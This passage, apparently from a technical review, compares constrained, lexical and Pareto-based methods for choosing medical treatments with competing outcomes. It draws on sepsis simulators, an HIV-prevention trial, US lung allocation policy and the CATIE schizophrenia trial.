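MedGym gives a cleaner test of whether limits work, because it compares algorithms with and without them on the same simulated patients. It counts up to three safety breaches at each decision: a vasopressor dose at or above a set maximum, blood lactate of 4.0 mmol/L or more, and oxygen saturation of 88% or less. The constrained policies had to average no more than 0.1 breaches per decision. A policy could meet this limit and still leave one patient in ten with high lactate at every decision, if there were no other breaches.

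Wang and colleagues tested the policies on simulators of 70 patients. The table gives the average share of time with lactate below 4.0 for one algorithm, with decisions at fixed intervals:

| Simulator used for training | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The same patient's | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| A group of similar patients' | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| All training patients' combined | 91.2% | 89.2% |

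The limit helped when the policy was trained and tested on the same simulator, which is unrealistically favourable. It brought no consistent benefit when the policy was trained on other patients. The small losses in the lower two rows are well within the variation between patients, so they don't show that the limit made outcomes worse. Even a strict constraint applies only to the harm that the algorithm's model predicts. A likely explanation for the lack of consistent benefit is that the algorithm enforced the limit on a model of a typical patient, and the test patients differed from that model.

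The thresholds for hard constraints are also not fully settled. OGSRL treats an oxygen saturation below 92% as unsafe and MedGym uses 88%, although both papers concern sepsis, use the same database and have four authors in common. Two of the four, Akifumi Wachi and Xun Shen, also wrote the survey of constraint types with Yanan Sui and worked on the continuous-time method, so the results do not come from independent groups.

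### When no treatment meets the limit

The patients who most need help are the most likely to have no acceptable option. In MedGym, a few patients who start with high lactate account for most of the variation in how far and how long lactate exceeds the limit. These patients are already over the limit before the software makes its first decision. A limit on treatment harm can also leave a patient with no acceptable option. If the risk of harm from every treatment in the worked example were 12 percentage points higher for a frailer patient, even D, which has the lowest risk, would reach 13%, and a 10% limit would rule out all five treatments.

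The designer has to decide in advance what the software does when no treatment satisfies the safety constraints. It could make no recommendation, which leaves doctors without advice in the hardest cases. It could use a weighted sum, but someone would have to supply the weights that the constraints were supposed to make unnecessary. Or it could choose the treatment with the least harm.

When no policy can bring harm within the limit, a Lagrangian keeps raising λ until harm outweighs everything else. It therefore tends towards the least harmful treatment, even though no one decided that it should. In the example, the frail patient would get D, which has the lowest survival of the five treatments. This may be the opposite of what the patient wants, since someone who expects to die without strong treatment has more reason than most to accept a risk.

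An average limit makes outright failure less likely, but it can restrict other patients' treatment. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients face a 40% risk of serious harm under any treatment, and the hospital's average limit is 10%. The other 90 must then average no more than 6.7%. If they resemble the patient in the worked example, fewer than half of them can have B. The rest have to take C and lose four points of survival because other patients are at high risk.

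### The weights inside a limit

Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* that choosing constraints is an implicit way of choosing a composite outcome. Unless strong clinical evidence supports a limit, they say, it has many of the same problems as a set of weights. In their example, a trial of online HIV-prevention programmes for adolescent men who have sex with men, the most important outcome was unsafe sex with casual partners, followed by HIV testing and then confidence in using condoms. A constrained design would minimise unsafe sex subject to minimum levels of testing and confidence. If a programme eliminated unsafe sex but left participants' confidence slightly below the minimum, this design could reject it in favour of one that left some unsafe sex but met both minimums. Their own method ranks the outcomes by priority instead.

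The shadow price shows that they are largely right, and that the hidden weight can be worse than any that a designer would write down. Suppose a patient has only two treatments. One offers 90% survival with an 11% risk of harm, the other 60% survival with a 10% risk. A 10% limit on harm rules out the first, so the patient gets the treatment with 60% survival. A weighted sum would lead to the same choice only if one point of harm counted as much as at least 30 points of survival. For the patient in the worked example, the same limit corresponded to a weight below 0.67. A hospital that applies one limit to everybody therefore weights harm very differently for different patients, and the written rule doesn't reveal this.

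Differences in harm below the limit do not affect the ranking. A treatment with 88.1% survival and 10% harm therefore ranks above one with 88.0% survival and 1% harm if both are within the limit, although hardly anyone would choose the first. A designer can fix this by giving harm below the limit a small weight, but the result is then a scalar utility with a cut-off.

A limit on harm isn't always equivalent to a weight on harm, though. If the worked example included a sixth treatment with 85.5% survival and 7% harm, a 9% limit would select it, but no weight would, because it beats B only if the weight is above 0.83 and beats C only if the weight is below 0.5. The limit would then have no shadow price unless the hospital were willing to randomize between treatments.

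Limits also have a practical defence. Clinicians sometimes have good evidence about a threshold, such as a dose above which an organ fails, but none about the exchange rate between organ damage and survival. Duke and colleagues allow for this case. A patient may also find it easier to say "no more than a one in ten chance of serious harm" than to give a weight to harm. When a threshold has no such basis, it is sensible to calculate the shadow price for a range of patients and show it to the people who set the limit. If it is 30 points of survival per point of harm, they will probably want to change the limit.

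### What constrained policies lose

With an ordinary scalar reward, some fixed policy is best for every patient, whatever mix of patients the hospital admits, and it never needs to choose at random. Shakerinava and colleagues object that constrained problems lack both guarantees, because a constraint violates the independence axiom as well as continuity.

The worked example shows each failure. Suppose a hospital limits average harm to 9% and all its patients are like the one in the table. Giving everyone C produces 84% survival and leaves most of the harm allowance unused. Under the best policy, five patients in six get B and the rest get C, for an average harm of exactly 9% and survival of 87.3%. Because the patients are alike, the hospital has to choose at random who gets which treatment.

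Suppose half the hospital's patients have a different illness, with a harmless cure. The 9% limit on average risk then allows an 18% risk for the other half, and the best policy gives A to four in five of them and B to the rest. Nothing about these patients or their illness has changed, but because the other patients are safe, most of them now get a treatment that doubles their risk of serious harm.

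Under a 9% limit on harm, C is acceptable and B is not. Mixing each with an equal chance of D lowers the harm to 2.5% for the mixture with C and 5.5% for the mixture with B. Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with B is now preferred because its survival is higher, 83% against 81%. Adding the same chance of D to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

These failures matter most when the limit applies to an average. If the hospital applies the 9% limit to the treatment each patient actually receives, the lottery disappears and other patients no longer affect the choice. Everyone like the patient in the table gets C, and average survival is 3.3 points lower than under the lottery. Many doctors would accept that loss for a rule they can explain to a patient. But most algorithms for learning constrained policies, including those behind OGSRL and MedGym, work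 with averages because a Lagrangian can handle them. Shakerinava and colleagues show that lexical priorities, which give up only continuity, keep both guarantees.

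## Lexical priorities

Lexical priorities rank outcomes by importance and consider a lower-ranked outcome only when options tie on every higher-ranked one, just as dictionary order depends on the second letter only among words that share the first. The designer must choose the order of importance but doesn't need to set weights or a limit on harm.

To state it exactly, write each treatment's results as a vector, which here is just a list of scores *u* = (*u₁*, *u₂*, …) with the most important first and higher scores better. Then *u* ranks above *v* if, for some position *k*,

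*u₁* = *v₁*, …, *uₖ₋₁* = *vₖ₋₁* and *uₖ* > *vₖ*

The worked example puts survival first, then harm, then treatment days. A is (90, −20, −12) and B is (88, −10, −8), so A ranks above B on survival alone.

Hausner's 1954 theorem gives the conditions under which preferences follow this rule, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does for scalar utility. As Shakerinava and colleagues state it, a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by a vector of utilities, with the person preferring the treatment whose expected utilities rank higher in lexical order. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough. Preferences determine the vector less tightly than they determine a scalar utility. For instance, adding ten times the survival score to the harm score changes no choice, because harm counts only between treatments with equal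 survival. The theorem doesn't specify how to order the entries or how many there should be.

### Safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues look for a condition under which two entries are enough. They suppose that one result is infinitely bad, and call the condition Safety First. If death is that result, and *p* and *q* are any two treatments that cannot cause it, then for every probability *ε* above zero

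*ε*·death + (1 − *ε*)·*p* is worse than *q*

If avoiding death has lexical priority, a treatment *p* that cures the patient but carries a one-in-a-million chance of death is worse than a treatment *q* that carries no risk of death but leaves them in constant pain. If preferences among the other outcomes still meet all four axioms, the person compares any two treatments by the probability of avoiding death and considers what happens to survivors only when those probabilities are equal.

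A lexical order considers its second objective only when options tie on the first, and in medicine they almost never tie. Nearly every treatment carries some risk of death, and two treatments seldom carry exactly the same risk, so an order that puts survival first decides nearly every choice on survival alone. The five treatments in the worked example all differ in survival, so this order picks A, and would still pick A if it harmed 60% of patients and took up every day of the month. Anyone who applied the order consistently would refuse a hip replacement, because the operation carries a risk of death and a worn hip is seldom fatal. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexical objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

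A strict order also treats estimates as more certain than they are. If the survival figures for A and B each came from 1,000 patients, the standard error of the two-point difference between them would be about 1.4 points. A's lead could easily be due to chance, but the strict order would choose A because of it, despite ten points of extra harm.

### Slack

The usual repair is slack, a difference on a higher-ranked outcome that counts as a tie. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a series of cuts. Start with the set Π₀ of all policies. For each outcome *i* in order of priority, keep

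Πᵢ = the policies in Πᵢ₋₁ whose value on outcome *i* is within *εᵢ* of the best value in Πᵢ₋₁

where *εᵢ* is the slack. For the worked example, with survival and harm as the two outcomes, this gives:

| Rule | Left after the first cut | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Survival first, no slack | A | A |
| Survival first, 3 points of slack, then least harm | A, B | B |
| Survival first, 6 points of slack, then least harm | A, B, C | C |
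| Harm first, no slack | D | D |

With survival ranked first, a slack of 2 to just under 6 points leads to B, and a slack of 6 to just under 12 points leads to C. At 12 points, D also falls within the slack and is chosen. The designer does not have to choose a weight but does have to choose a slack, and the choice of treatment is about as sensitive to the slack as it would be to a weight.

With slack, the lexical rule becomes a hard constraint. Three points of slack on survival means choosing the treatment with the least harm among those with at least 87% survival. Unlike an ordinary limit, this one moves with the best treatment available, so at least one option always meets it. The frail patient for whom every treatment broke the 10% limit on harm would still get B under three points of slack. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*,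 compare slack, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, with a fixed threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes. In a lexical order, a fixed threshold caps the higher-ranked outcome, so all treatments with at least 87% survival tie on that outcome. If none reaches 87%, the rule selects the one with the best survival, so this version also always leaves an option.

Because the limit depends on the best available survival rate, adding a treatment can change the choice even if the rule rejects that treatment. Suppose a new drug offers 92% survival with a 30% risk of serious harm. With three points of slack, the minimum survival rate rises to 89%, which excludes B. The rule then chooses A, which has a lower risk of serious harm than the new drug, and the patient's risk rises from 10% to 20%.

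Designers also have to measure slack from the best option, not between pairs of options. If two treatments tie on survival whenever they are within four points of each other, B beats A because it does less harm, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because its survival is six points higher, which exceeds the slack. The preferences form a cycle, so no treatment is best.

Slack also reintroduces the lottery problem seen in constrained policies. If the slack applies to average survival across similar patients, a hospital can do better than giving everyone B by giving B to three patients in four and C to the rest. Average survival is then exactly 87%, and average harm falls to 8.5%.

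Learning a lexical policy is also harder. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates a treatment's value from its immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. Tercan and Prabhu point out that this equation fails for lexical goals with thresholds, so the standard algorithm is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge, but for the version that learns the value of each action, the main proof requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which is too small to allow any clinical slack.

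### Prioritised outcomes in a randomised trial

Duke and colleagues worked out a more careful version for treatment in several stages. It takes a patient's history and the average result of each outcome under each policy, coded so that higher is better, and proceeds as follows:

1. Clinicians set a threshold of indifference for each outcome. Differences no larger than the threshold don't matter clinically.
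2. For each outcome separately, the method collects the near-optimal policies, meaning those within the threshold of the best result that any policy could achieve on that outcome.
3. It takes the near-optimal set for the most important outcome and intersects it with the next set, then the next, stopping before the intersection becomes empty.
4. If all the sets overlap, it picks the policy in the overlap that is best on the most important outcome. If they don't, it picks the one that is best on the first outcome whose set didn't fit.

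The tie-break in step 4 distinguishes this method from plain slack. Suppose the thresholds in the worked example are 6 points of survival, 9 points of harm and 7 treatment days. A, B and C are near-optimal on survival, and B, C and D are near-optimal on both harm and days. B and C are in all three sets, so the method picks B, which has better survival. Plain slack of six points would pick C. Once a clinician has declared the difference in harm unimportant, it makes sense to choose between the remaining options by survival.

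With tighter thresholds of 3 points, 3 points and 2 days, only A and B are near-optimal on survival, and only C and D are near-optimal on harm. The sets don't overlap, so the method picks the less harmful of A and B, which is again B.

Duke and colleagues prove a lemma that any policy better than the method's choice by a clinically meaningful amount on some outcome must be meaningfully short of the best on a more important one. C, for example, has six points less harm than B, but its survival is six points below the best, and the threshold allows three. The lemma covers outcomes only down to the one where the sets stopped overlapping. If another treatment had B's survival, 10.1% harm and two treatment days a month, the method would still choose B under the tighter thresholds, imposing six extra days a month to avoid a tenth of a point of harm.

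Duke and colleagues also write their ordering as a single number, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Unlike a scalar utility in the usual sense, this number can change when a new treatment becomes available, even if nothing about the existing treatments has changed.

They tested the method on four simulated trials, each with 1,000 patients and two stages of treatment, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. This is the first of the four, in which the threshold for every outcome was 0.1:

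| Policy | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised | 1.30 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Best for the first outcome alone | 1.40 | −0.06 | 0.45 |
| Equal weights | 0.79 | 1.29 | 0.74 |

The prioritised policy gave up 0.1 on the first outcome, as much as the threshold allowed, and gained 0.25 on the second. In the other three simulations, its loss on the first outcome also stayed within the threshold. These results show that the method follows a ranking, but they do not show whether the ranking is good. Anyone who thinks the three outcomes matter about equally would prefer the equal-weights policy, which has a much higher total.

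Duke and colleagues then searched for the weighted sum that best reproduced each prioritised policy, hoping to learn how much each outcome counted. The match was close in the first two simulations. In the fourth, the policy trained on the weighted sum scored −2.55 on the second outcome, compared with −1.38 for the prioritised policy. It also did slightly worse on the first outcome and better only on the third. So a fixed set of weights can't always reproduce the results of a ranking, even when the weights are chosen to match it.

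The clinical data came from the HIV-prevention trial, whose analysis included 1,024 participants. Those who didn't respond to their first programme were randomised once or twice more. The table lists the three outcomes in order of priority.

| Policy | Avoided condomless casual sex | Had a test | Confidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised | 91% | 9% | 0.79 |
| Best for casual sex alone | 91% | 4% | 0.73 |
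| Best for testing alone | 78% | 13% | 0.73 |
| Best for confidence alone | 80% | 8% | 0.80 |
| Best fixed sequence for casual sex | 83% | 5% | 0.72 |

The prioritised policy did as well on the top-priority outcome as the policy that targeted casual sex alone, and better on the other two outcomes. An estimated 9% of participants had condomless casual sex under the prioritised policy, compared with 17% under the best fixed sequence of programmes.

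These estimates are better supported than the ones for sepsis. The trial assigned programmes at random, so the probabilities that off-policy evaluation needs are known. Duke and colleagues also learned the policy from half the participants and evaluated it on the other half. Still, the policy's performance remains an estimate until somebody assigns new participants to it.

The thresholds are harder to defend. Duke and colleagues used 0.05 for all three outcomes, which means five percentage points for testing. But the estimated testing rates ran only from 4% to 13%, so the threshold covers more than half the range. A public-health department might well care about the difference between 9% and 13%, which this threshold treats as a tie.

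### The win ratio

Trials already use lexical comparisons to calculate a statistic called the win ratio. The analyst pairs each patient in one group with each patient in the other and compares them on the most important outcome, such as length of survival. If that outcome doesn't decide the comparison, perhaps because one patient left the study early, the analyst moves to the next most important outcome, and so on. In its usual form, the win ratio is the number of pairs the new treatment wins divided by the number it loses. Duke and colleagues extend the idea to policies with several stages and count clinically unimportant differences as ties.

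They also warn that win ratios need not be transitive. A small case shows why. Suppose there are three treatments, and each gives one of three survival times with equal probability:

| Treatment | Possible survival (months) |
|---|---|
| X | 2, 4 or 9 |
| Y | 1, 6 or 8 |
| Z | 3, 5 or 7 |

X wins five of the nine possible pairings with Y, Y wins five of nine against Z, and Z wins five of nine against X. Each win ratio is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, so X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, although average survival is five months under all three. The lower-ranked outcomes can't break this cycle, because no pairing ties on survival.

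The win ratio cannot be the sole basis for software that must choose among three or more treatments, because there may be no best treatment by that measure. This matters little in a trial of one drug against a placebo, which compares only two groups.

### Inferring a ranking from decisions

Researchers can try to infer a ranking of objectives from people's choices, as others have tried to infer weights. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, assume that a decision-maker has several reward functions in order of priority and ignores small differences in each. Their method estimates the functions, their order and the size of the differences that count as ties. It allows for inconsistent choices by treating preferences as probabilistic, with a preference becoming more likely as the difference grows.

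One study fitted both a single reward and a lexical one to data on liver transplants in the United States in 2019, covering 4,070 patients, 3,942 donated organs and about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received an organ and one who could have. "Need" measured how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and "benefit" how many days the organ would add. Under the single reward, one day of need counted for as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. Under the lexical one, a patient whose need was greater by more than about 65 days had priority regardless of the benefit to the other, and benefit decided when needs were closer.

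This fits how the system worked. The matching rules offered livers to patients according to how sick they were, and clinicians then decided whether to accept an offer or wait for a liver that would help their patient more. The ranking may therefore reflect two successive decisions by different people rather than any one person's view that need comes before benefit. It also describes what the system did and doesn't show that the system should have done it.

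In a second test, Hüyük and colleagues simulated chemotherapy. The simulated clinicians wanted to keep the average white blood cell count above a safe level and, subject to that, to shrink the tumour, but they chose at random half the time. From 1,000 expert comparisons of treatment courses, the lexical method predicted new preferences with 92.4% accuracy, against 89.1% for a single reward. The resulting policy beat the clinicians' own in 71.5% of comparisons, against 65.7% for the single-reward policy and 75.1% for the best possible one. The researchers had built lexical preferences into the simulated experts, so the result shows that the method can find a ranking that exists, but not whether real oncologists have one.

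### Why US lung allocation gave up ranked classes

The largest recent test of a ranked order in medicine ended when a weighted sum replaced the ranking. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which matches donated organs with patients in the United States, used to sort candidates for a pair of lungs into 36 ranked classes. Patients aged 12 or over who were within 250 nautical miles of the donor and had the same blood type came ahead of patients in that zone with a different but compatible blood type. A medical score combining urgency with expected survival after the transplant ranked patients only within each class.

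In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Miller and Alcorn (2021) argued to the OPTN board against ranking lung candidates by class. A patient with a compatible blood type 251 miles from the donor could have to wait behind a much less sick patient with an identical blood type 249 miles away. They also cited Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), who found that the weights that best imitated the old classes for adult donors were 81% for distance, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for age. When 196 patients, professionals and members of the public compared the factors in pairs, they favoured children, survival before and after transplant, and patients who are hard to match. Most put efficiency near the bottom.

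In March 2023 the OPTN replaced the classes with a composite score. Survival on the waiting list and survival after transplant each carry 25% of the points. Being under 18 carries 20%, being hard to match 15%, the efficiency of transporting the lungs 10%, and having previously donated an organ 5%. One lexical rule remains: if two patients have the same score, the one who has waited longer goes first. But the score runs to several decimal places, and HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, expects few ties, so here too the second priority should rarely affect the order.

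OPTN (2024) compared the year before the change with the year after. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, and deaths or removals for being too sick fell from 24 to 17. Six-month survival after transplant did not change, according to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. These improvements are large, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the score caused all of them. The 2024 annual report from SRTR, the national transplant registry, shows that the supply of donor lungs was also growing.

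A serious fault in the first version of the score made it harder for patients with type O blood to get a transplant. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients with other blood types (Medical Xpress, 2024). The new score sent more of these lungs to other patients. The old classes had probably protected type O patients by putting patients with the donor's own blood type first within each zone.

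The network found the problem through routine monitoring, proposed a correction in August 2023 and implemented it on 27 September, less than seven months after the score began. The correction, described in UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), gave type O patients 5 points for blood type, type B 2.2382, type A 0.3032 and type AB none. Over the next three months, transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6%, and waiting-list mortality stayed similar or fell for every blood type, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*.

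The weighted score harmed a group of patients that a ranked rule had protected, and the OPTN fixed this by changing a few published numbers. The case counts against this particular ranking as much as against ranking in general. Distance is an odd criterion to rank so high, and a 250-mile boundary is a crude way to measure it. Ranking urgency first would have avoided the problem of the patient at 251 miles. Without slack, though, it would also have sent lungs across the country to someone only marginally sicker than a patient nearby.

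Distance has since regained some influence. The median journey from donor to transplant hospital had grown from 193 nautical miles under the old classes to 417 after the blood-type correction. In May 2026 the OPTN raised the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight in proportion. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* attributes the change to a rise in lungs going to patients out of the official order. The network's own lung committee had voted unanimously to leave the weight alone for the time being. ISHLT (2026), the international society for heart and lung transplantation, objected that the rise had already reversed by the time the board voted, and that the OPTN hadn't finished modelling the effect on patients who are hard to match. The disputed increase is five percentage points, whereas distance carried about 81% of the weight under the ranked classes,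 though nobody had calculated that figure until the OPTN was preparing to abandon them.

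## Showing the Pareto-optimal options

The OPTN has to use one set of weights for all patients waiting for lungs because they compete for the same organs. A patient choosing between treatments usually isn't competing with anyone, so software can leave the weights unset, remove only the treatments that nobody should want, and show the rest.

The treatments to remove are the dominated ones. With each outcome scored so that higher is better, a treatment with scores *u* dominates one with scores *v* when

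*uᵢ* ≥ *vᵢ* for every outcome *i*, and *uⱼ* > *vⱼ* for at least one outcome *j*

A treatment is Pareto-optimal if no other treatment dominates it, and the Pareto set contains all such treatments. In the worked example, B and C both dominate E, so E is excluded. A, B, C and D stay because switching from any of them to another improves at least one outcome and worsens at least one other. The designer lists the outcomes and the direction in which each one improves, but doesn't supply weights, limits or a ranking.

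### An option that no weights select

Suppose the hospital can also offer a sixth treatment, F, with 88.5% survival, a 16% risk of serious harm and 11 treatment days a month. Only A has better survival, and A causes more harm and takes more days, so F is Pareto-optimal. Yet no weighted sum ever selects it. Compare F with giving A to 40% of patients and B to the other 60%:

| | One-year survival (%) | Serious harm (%) | Treatment days a month |
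|---|---|---|---|
| F | 88.5 | 16 | 11 |
| 40% A, 60% B | 88.8 | 14 | 9.6 |

The mixture is better than F on all three outcomes, so it scores higher than F under any positive weights. Its score is an average of A's and B's scores, so at least A or B must also score higher than F. A researcher who tried every possible combination of weights would find A, B, C and D, but not F.

Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give a starker case in which two extreme treatments score (1, 9) and (9, 1) on two outcomes and a moderate one scores (4.9, 4.9). The extremes average (5, 5), so a weighted sum always picks one of them, even though the moderate treatment is only 0.1 below that average on each outcome. Lizotte and Laber think a decision aid should show all three.

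According to a 2013 survey by Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, the omission matters only if each patient must get a definite treatment, in which case the software needs the whole Pareto set. If choosing at random is acceptable, the treatments that some set of weights selects are enough, because mixtures of them do at least as well as anything else. A hospital that cares only about its averages and is willing to assign treatments at random can therefore ignore F.

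A single patient can't take 40% of a treatment, but she could let a random draw decide between A and B. Before the draw, her chance of survival would be 88.8% and her risk of harm 14%, both better than with F. If she cares only about those two probabilities, and her preferences fit a weighted sum of them, she has no reason to want F.

Treatment days are different, because after the draw she faces either 8 or 12 days a month, not the average of 9.6. If the relative who drives her to the clinic can manage at most 11 days, she can't use A, and F has the best survival of the remaining treatments. Her preferences can still satisfy the axioms of the utility theorem, but they don't fit a weighted sum because the twelfth day is far worse for her than the eleventh. A search over weights will miss the treatment that suits patients with this kind of threshold, while a hard limit of 11 days would find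 it directly.

### Recommending a set of treatments

Exact dominance ignores the size of differences. It removes a treatment that is a tenth of a point worse on one outcome and equal on the others, even if that treatment is cheaper or the patient is allergic to the alternative. It also keeps a treatment that is a tenth of a point better on one outcome and far worse on all the rest.

Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, deal with this by asking clinicians for a clinically meaningful difference on each outcome: an improvement large enough to justify changing a patient's treatment if everything else stayed the same. Clinicians can answer for one outcome at a time, without weighing it against another. For two treatments and two outcomes, *Y* and *Z*, let *r* be the expected advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 2 on an outcome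 and Δ the meaningful difference. The rule recommends treatment 1 alone if

*r*ᵧ ≥ Δᵧ and *r*_z > −Δ_z, or *r*_z ≥ Δ_z and *r*ᵧ > −Δᵧ

where the subscript y or z marks the outcome. It recommends treatment 2 alone if the same holds with the treatments swapped, and otherwise it recommends both. A patient therefore gets two options when the outcomes conflict by a meaningful amount, and also when neither difference is big enough to matter. With more than two treatments, the software compares every pair and keeps those that no comparison eliminates.

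If the smallest meaningful differences in the worked example are three points of survival, two points of harm and one treatment day, B eliminates A. B has ten points less harm and four fewer treatment days, and A's two-point lead in survival is too small to count. C eliminates E, leaving B, C and D as the recommended set. A patient who would have accepted a lot of harm for two more points of survival never sees A, so choosing the thresholds settles that trade-off for her, much as choosing a weight would.

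Laber and colleagues measured the benefit of leaving the choice open by simulating three populations, in which the two outcomes favoured different treatments by meaningful amounts for 10%, 45% and 80% of patients. When such conflicts were common, a composite score whose weights differed only slightly from a patient's own could do almost as badly as always choosing the worst treatment in the recommended set. A doctor who picked the better of the recommended treatments 75% of the time did fairly well whatever the patient's preferences.

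The simulation assumes, but doesn't show, that doctors would match treatments to values 75% of the time, and this assumption accounts for most of the result. When conflicts are common, the rule eliminates few treatments, and Laber and colleagues found that choosing from the remaining treatments was then hardly better than choosing from all of them with the same skill.

The set can also depend heavily on which outcomes the designer lists. Laber and colleagues applied their rule to a depression trial that compared the drug nefazodone alone with the drug plus cognitive behavioural therapy. The two outcomes were depression and physical functioning. The rule nearly always included the combination and recommended the drug alone for only five patients. But neither outcome measured the burden of attending therapy, which required up to two clinic visits a week and which the researchers call substantial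 in both time and money. If visits had been a third outcome, the drug alone would have had an advantage for every patient, and the rule would probably have shown both options to far more of them.

### Why later stages force an enumeration

When treatment has several stages, the value of the first drug depends on what follows it. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the best treatment will follow. If the later recommendation is a set of options, nobody knows in advance which one the patient will get.

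Laber and colleagues therefore consider every later rule that always picks from the recommended sets. They work out the first-stage recommendation under each rule and combine the results, excluding a first treatment only if none of these rules would make it worth recommending. The number of rules grows very quickly. With twenty patients and two options for each, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rules.

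To make the problem manageable, the method includes only rules that give one treatment if a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics is positive and the other if it is negative. This also excludes rules that would treat nearly identical patients differently for no reason. Standard optimisation software can list all the remaining rules in under a minute.

### Results from the CATIE trial

Both groups of researchers tested their methods on CATIE, an 18-month American trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia with 1,460 patients. Most started on one of five randomly assigned drugs: olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. Patients who stopped because of side effects or poor results could move to a second phase and receive another randomly assigned drug. The two outcomes were symptom severity and body mass index (BMI), since many of these drugs cause weight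 gain. The researchers converted both to percentiles, with higher scores being better.

Laber and colleagues treated a difference of five percentile points as meaningful. Among the 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, olanzapine was better than the alternatives by about 6.5 points on symptoms and worse by about 8 on weight. Both differences exceeded the threshold, so the method presented both options for every patient.

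For the 56 patients whose first drug hadn't controlled their symptoms, clozapine scored about 19 points better on symptoms, and the rule recommended it alone for most of them. The leanest quarter were offered both options, because the model predicted that they would do slightly more than five points worse on weight with clozapine. That prediction depends on an estimated link between a patient's starting weight and the drug's effect on weight, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Whether those patients were offered a choice therefore depended largely on noise. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) addresses this by returning several treatments when the data can't distinguish their effects. Other methods return every treatment that comes close enough to the best, which is a form of satisficing.

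Lizotte and Laber extended the approach to any number of treatments and stages, and found that comparing pairs causes trouble here, as it does with slack. If the meaningful difference in survival in the worked example is raised from three points to five, B still eliminates A, and C now eliminates B, because B's four-point survival lead over C no longer counts. But C doesn't eliminate A, because A's survival is six points better. If the hospital offers only A, C and D, all three are in the set. If it adds B, the set shrinks to C and D, so adding a treatment that the rule doesn't recommend has removed another one.

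Lizotte and Laber consider this unacceptable. Their replacement rule drops a treatment only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better by more than the meaningful difference on at least one. Treatments that the pairwise rule would eliminate stay in the set, but the software can attach a warning that they are much worse on one outcome and only slightly better on another. In the example, A and B would both stay, with warnings.

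They then counted how many of the five starting drugs each rule would keep, averaged over the patients in the trial:

| A drug stays if | Mean number kept | Patients for whom at least one drug drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Some fixed set of weights selects it | 2.26 | 100% |
| It is Pareto-optimal under some later policy | 4.14 | 68% |
| No drug is clearly better under some later policy, and it has no warning | 4.30 | 55% |
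| No drug is clearly better under any later policy | 2.56 | 100% |

For many patients, the search over weights kept only olanzapine, which was best for symptoms, and ziprasidone, which was best for body weight. These two eliminated the more moderate drugs, just as A and B eliminate F. The rise from 2.26 to 4.14 occurs both because the Pareto version can keep those moderate drugs and because it allows a patient's priorities to change between phases. Such changes are realistic, since someone who has gained 10 kilograms on a drug may care more about body weight than before. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

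Lizotte and Laber argue that, of two acceptable rules, the one that leaves more choice is better. That is debatable when the rule removes, on average, fewer than one of five drugs. A psychiatrist who learns that four of the five remain reasonable hasn't learned much. A list of each drug's expected results, in units that doctor and patient both understand, is probably more useful, and Lizotte and Laber do recommend showing it.

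The last rule in the table keeps only drugs that remain good choices whatever the doctor later picks from the recommended sets. This protects patients from a bad sequence of choices but leaves the doctor about 1.7 fewer options.

The method also has a computational limit. In the group that stopped because of side effects, more than 10¹²⁴ later policies were consistent with the recommended sets. Restricting the search to policies that the statistical model could produce cut the number to 1,213. It still rises steeply with the number of patient characteristics in the model, and in the worst case exponentially with the number of stages.

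### Asking which weights favour each treatment

A set of four treatments leaves a patient wondering which one suits someone like her. The usual approach is to ask for her weights and calculate the answer. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy reversed this in *Inverse Preference Elicitation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2010), which asks of each treatment what preferences would make it the right choice. For the worked example, with treatment days at their default weight, the answer is short:

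| One extra death counts for as much as | Best treatment |
|---|---|
| More than 6.3 extra serious harms | A |
| 1.7 to 6.3 | B |
| 0.5 to 1.7 | C |
| Fewer than 0.5 | D |

A patient can use this table without a precise weight. If she is sure that dying is worse than being seriously harmed, but less than ten times worse, she can rule out D and concentrate on the boundaries between A, B and C. If her weight is near a boundary, the two treatments on either side are about equally good for her, and she can decide by cost or convenience.

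*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), by the same three researchers, works this out for two-stage treatments and applies it to CATIE. For patients whose first drug hadn't controlled their symptoms, clozapine was best unless they cared strongly about body weight. Among starting drugs, olanzapine was best for those who cared only about symptoms and ziprasidone for those who cared only about body weight. Perphenazine and quetiapine weren't best under any weighting of the outcomes, at any level of symptoms.

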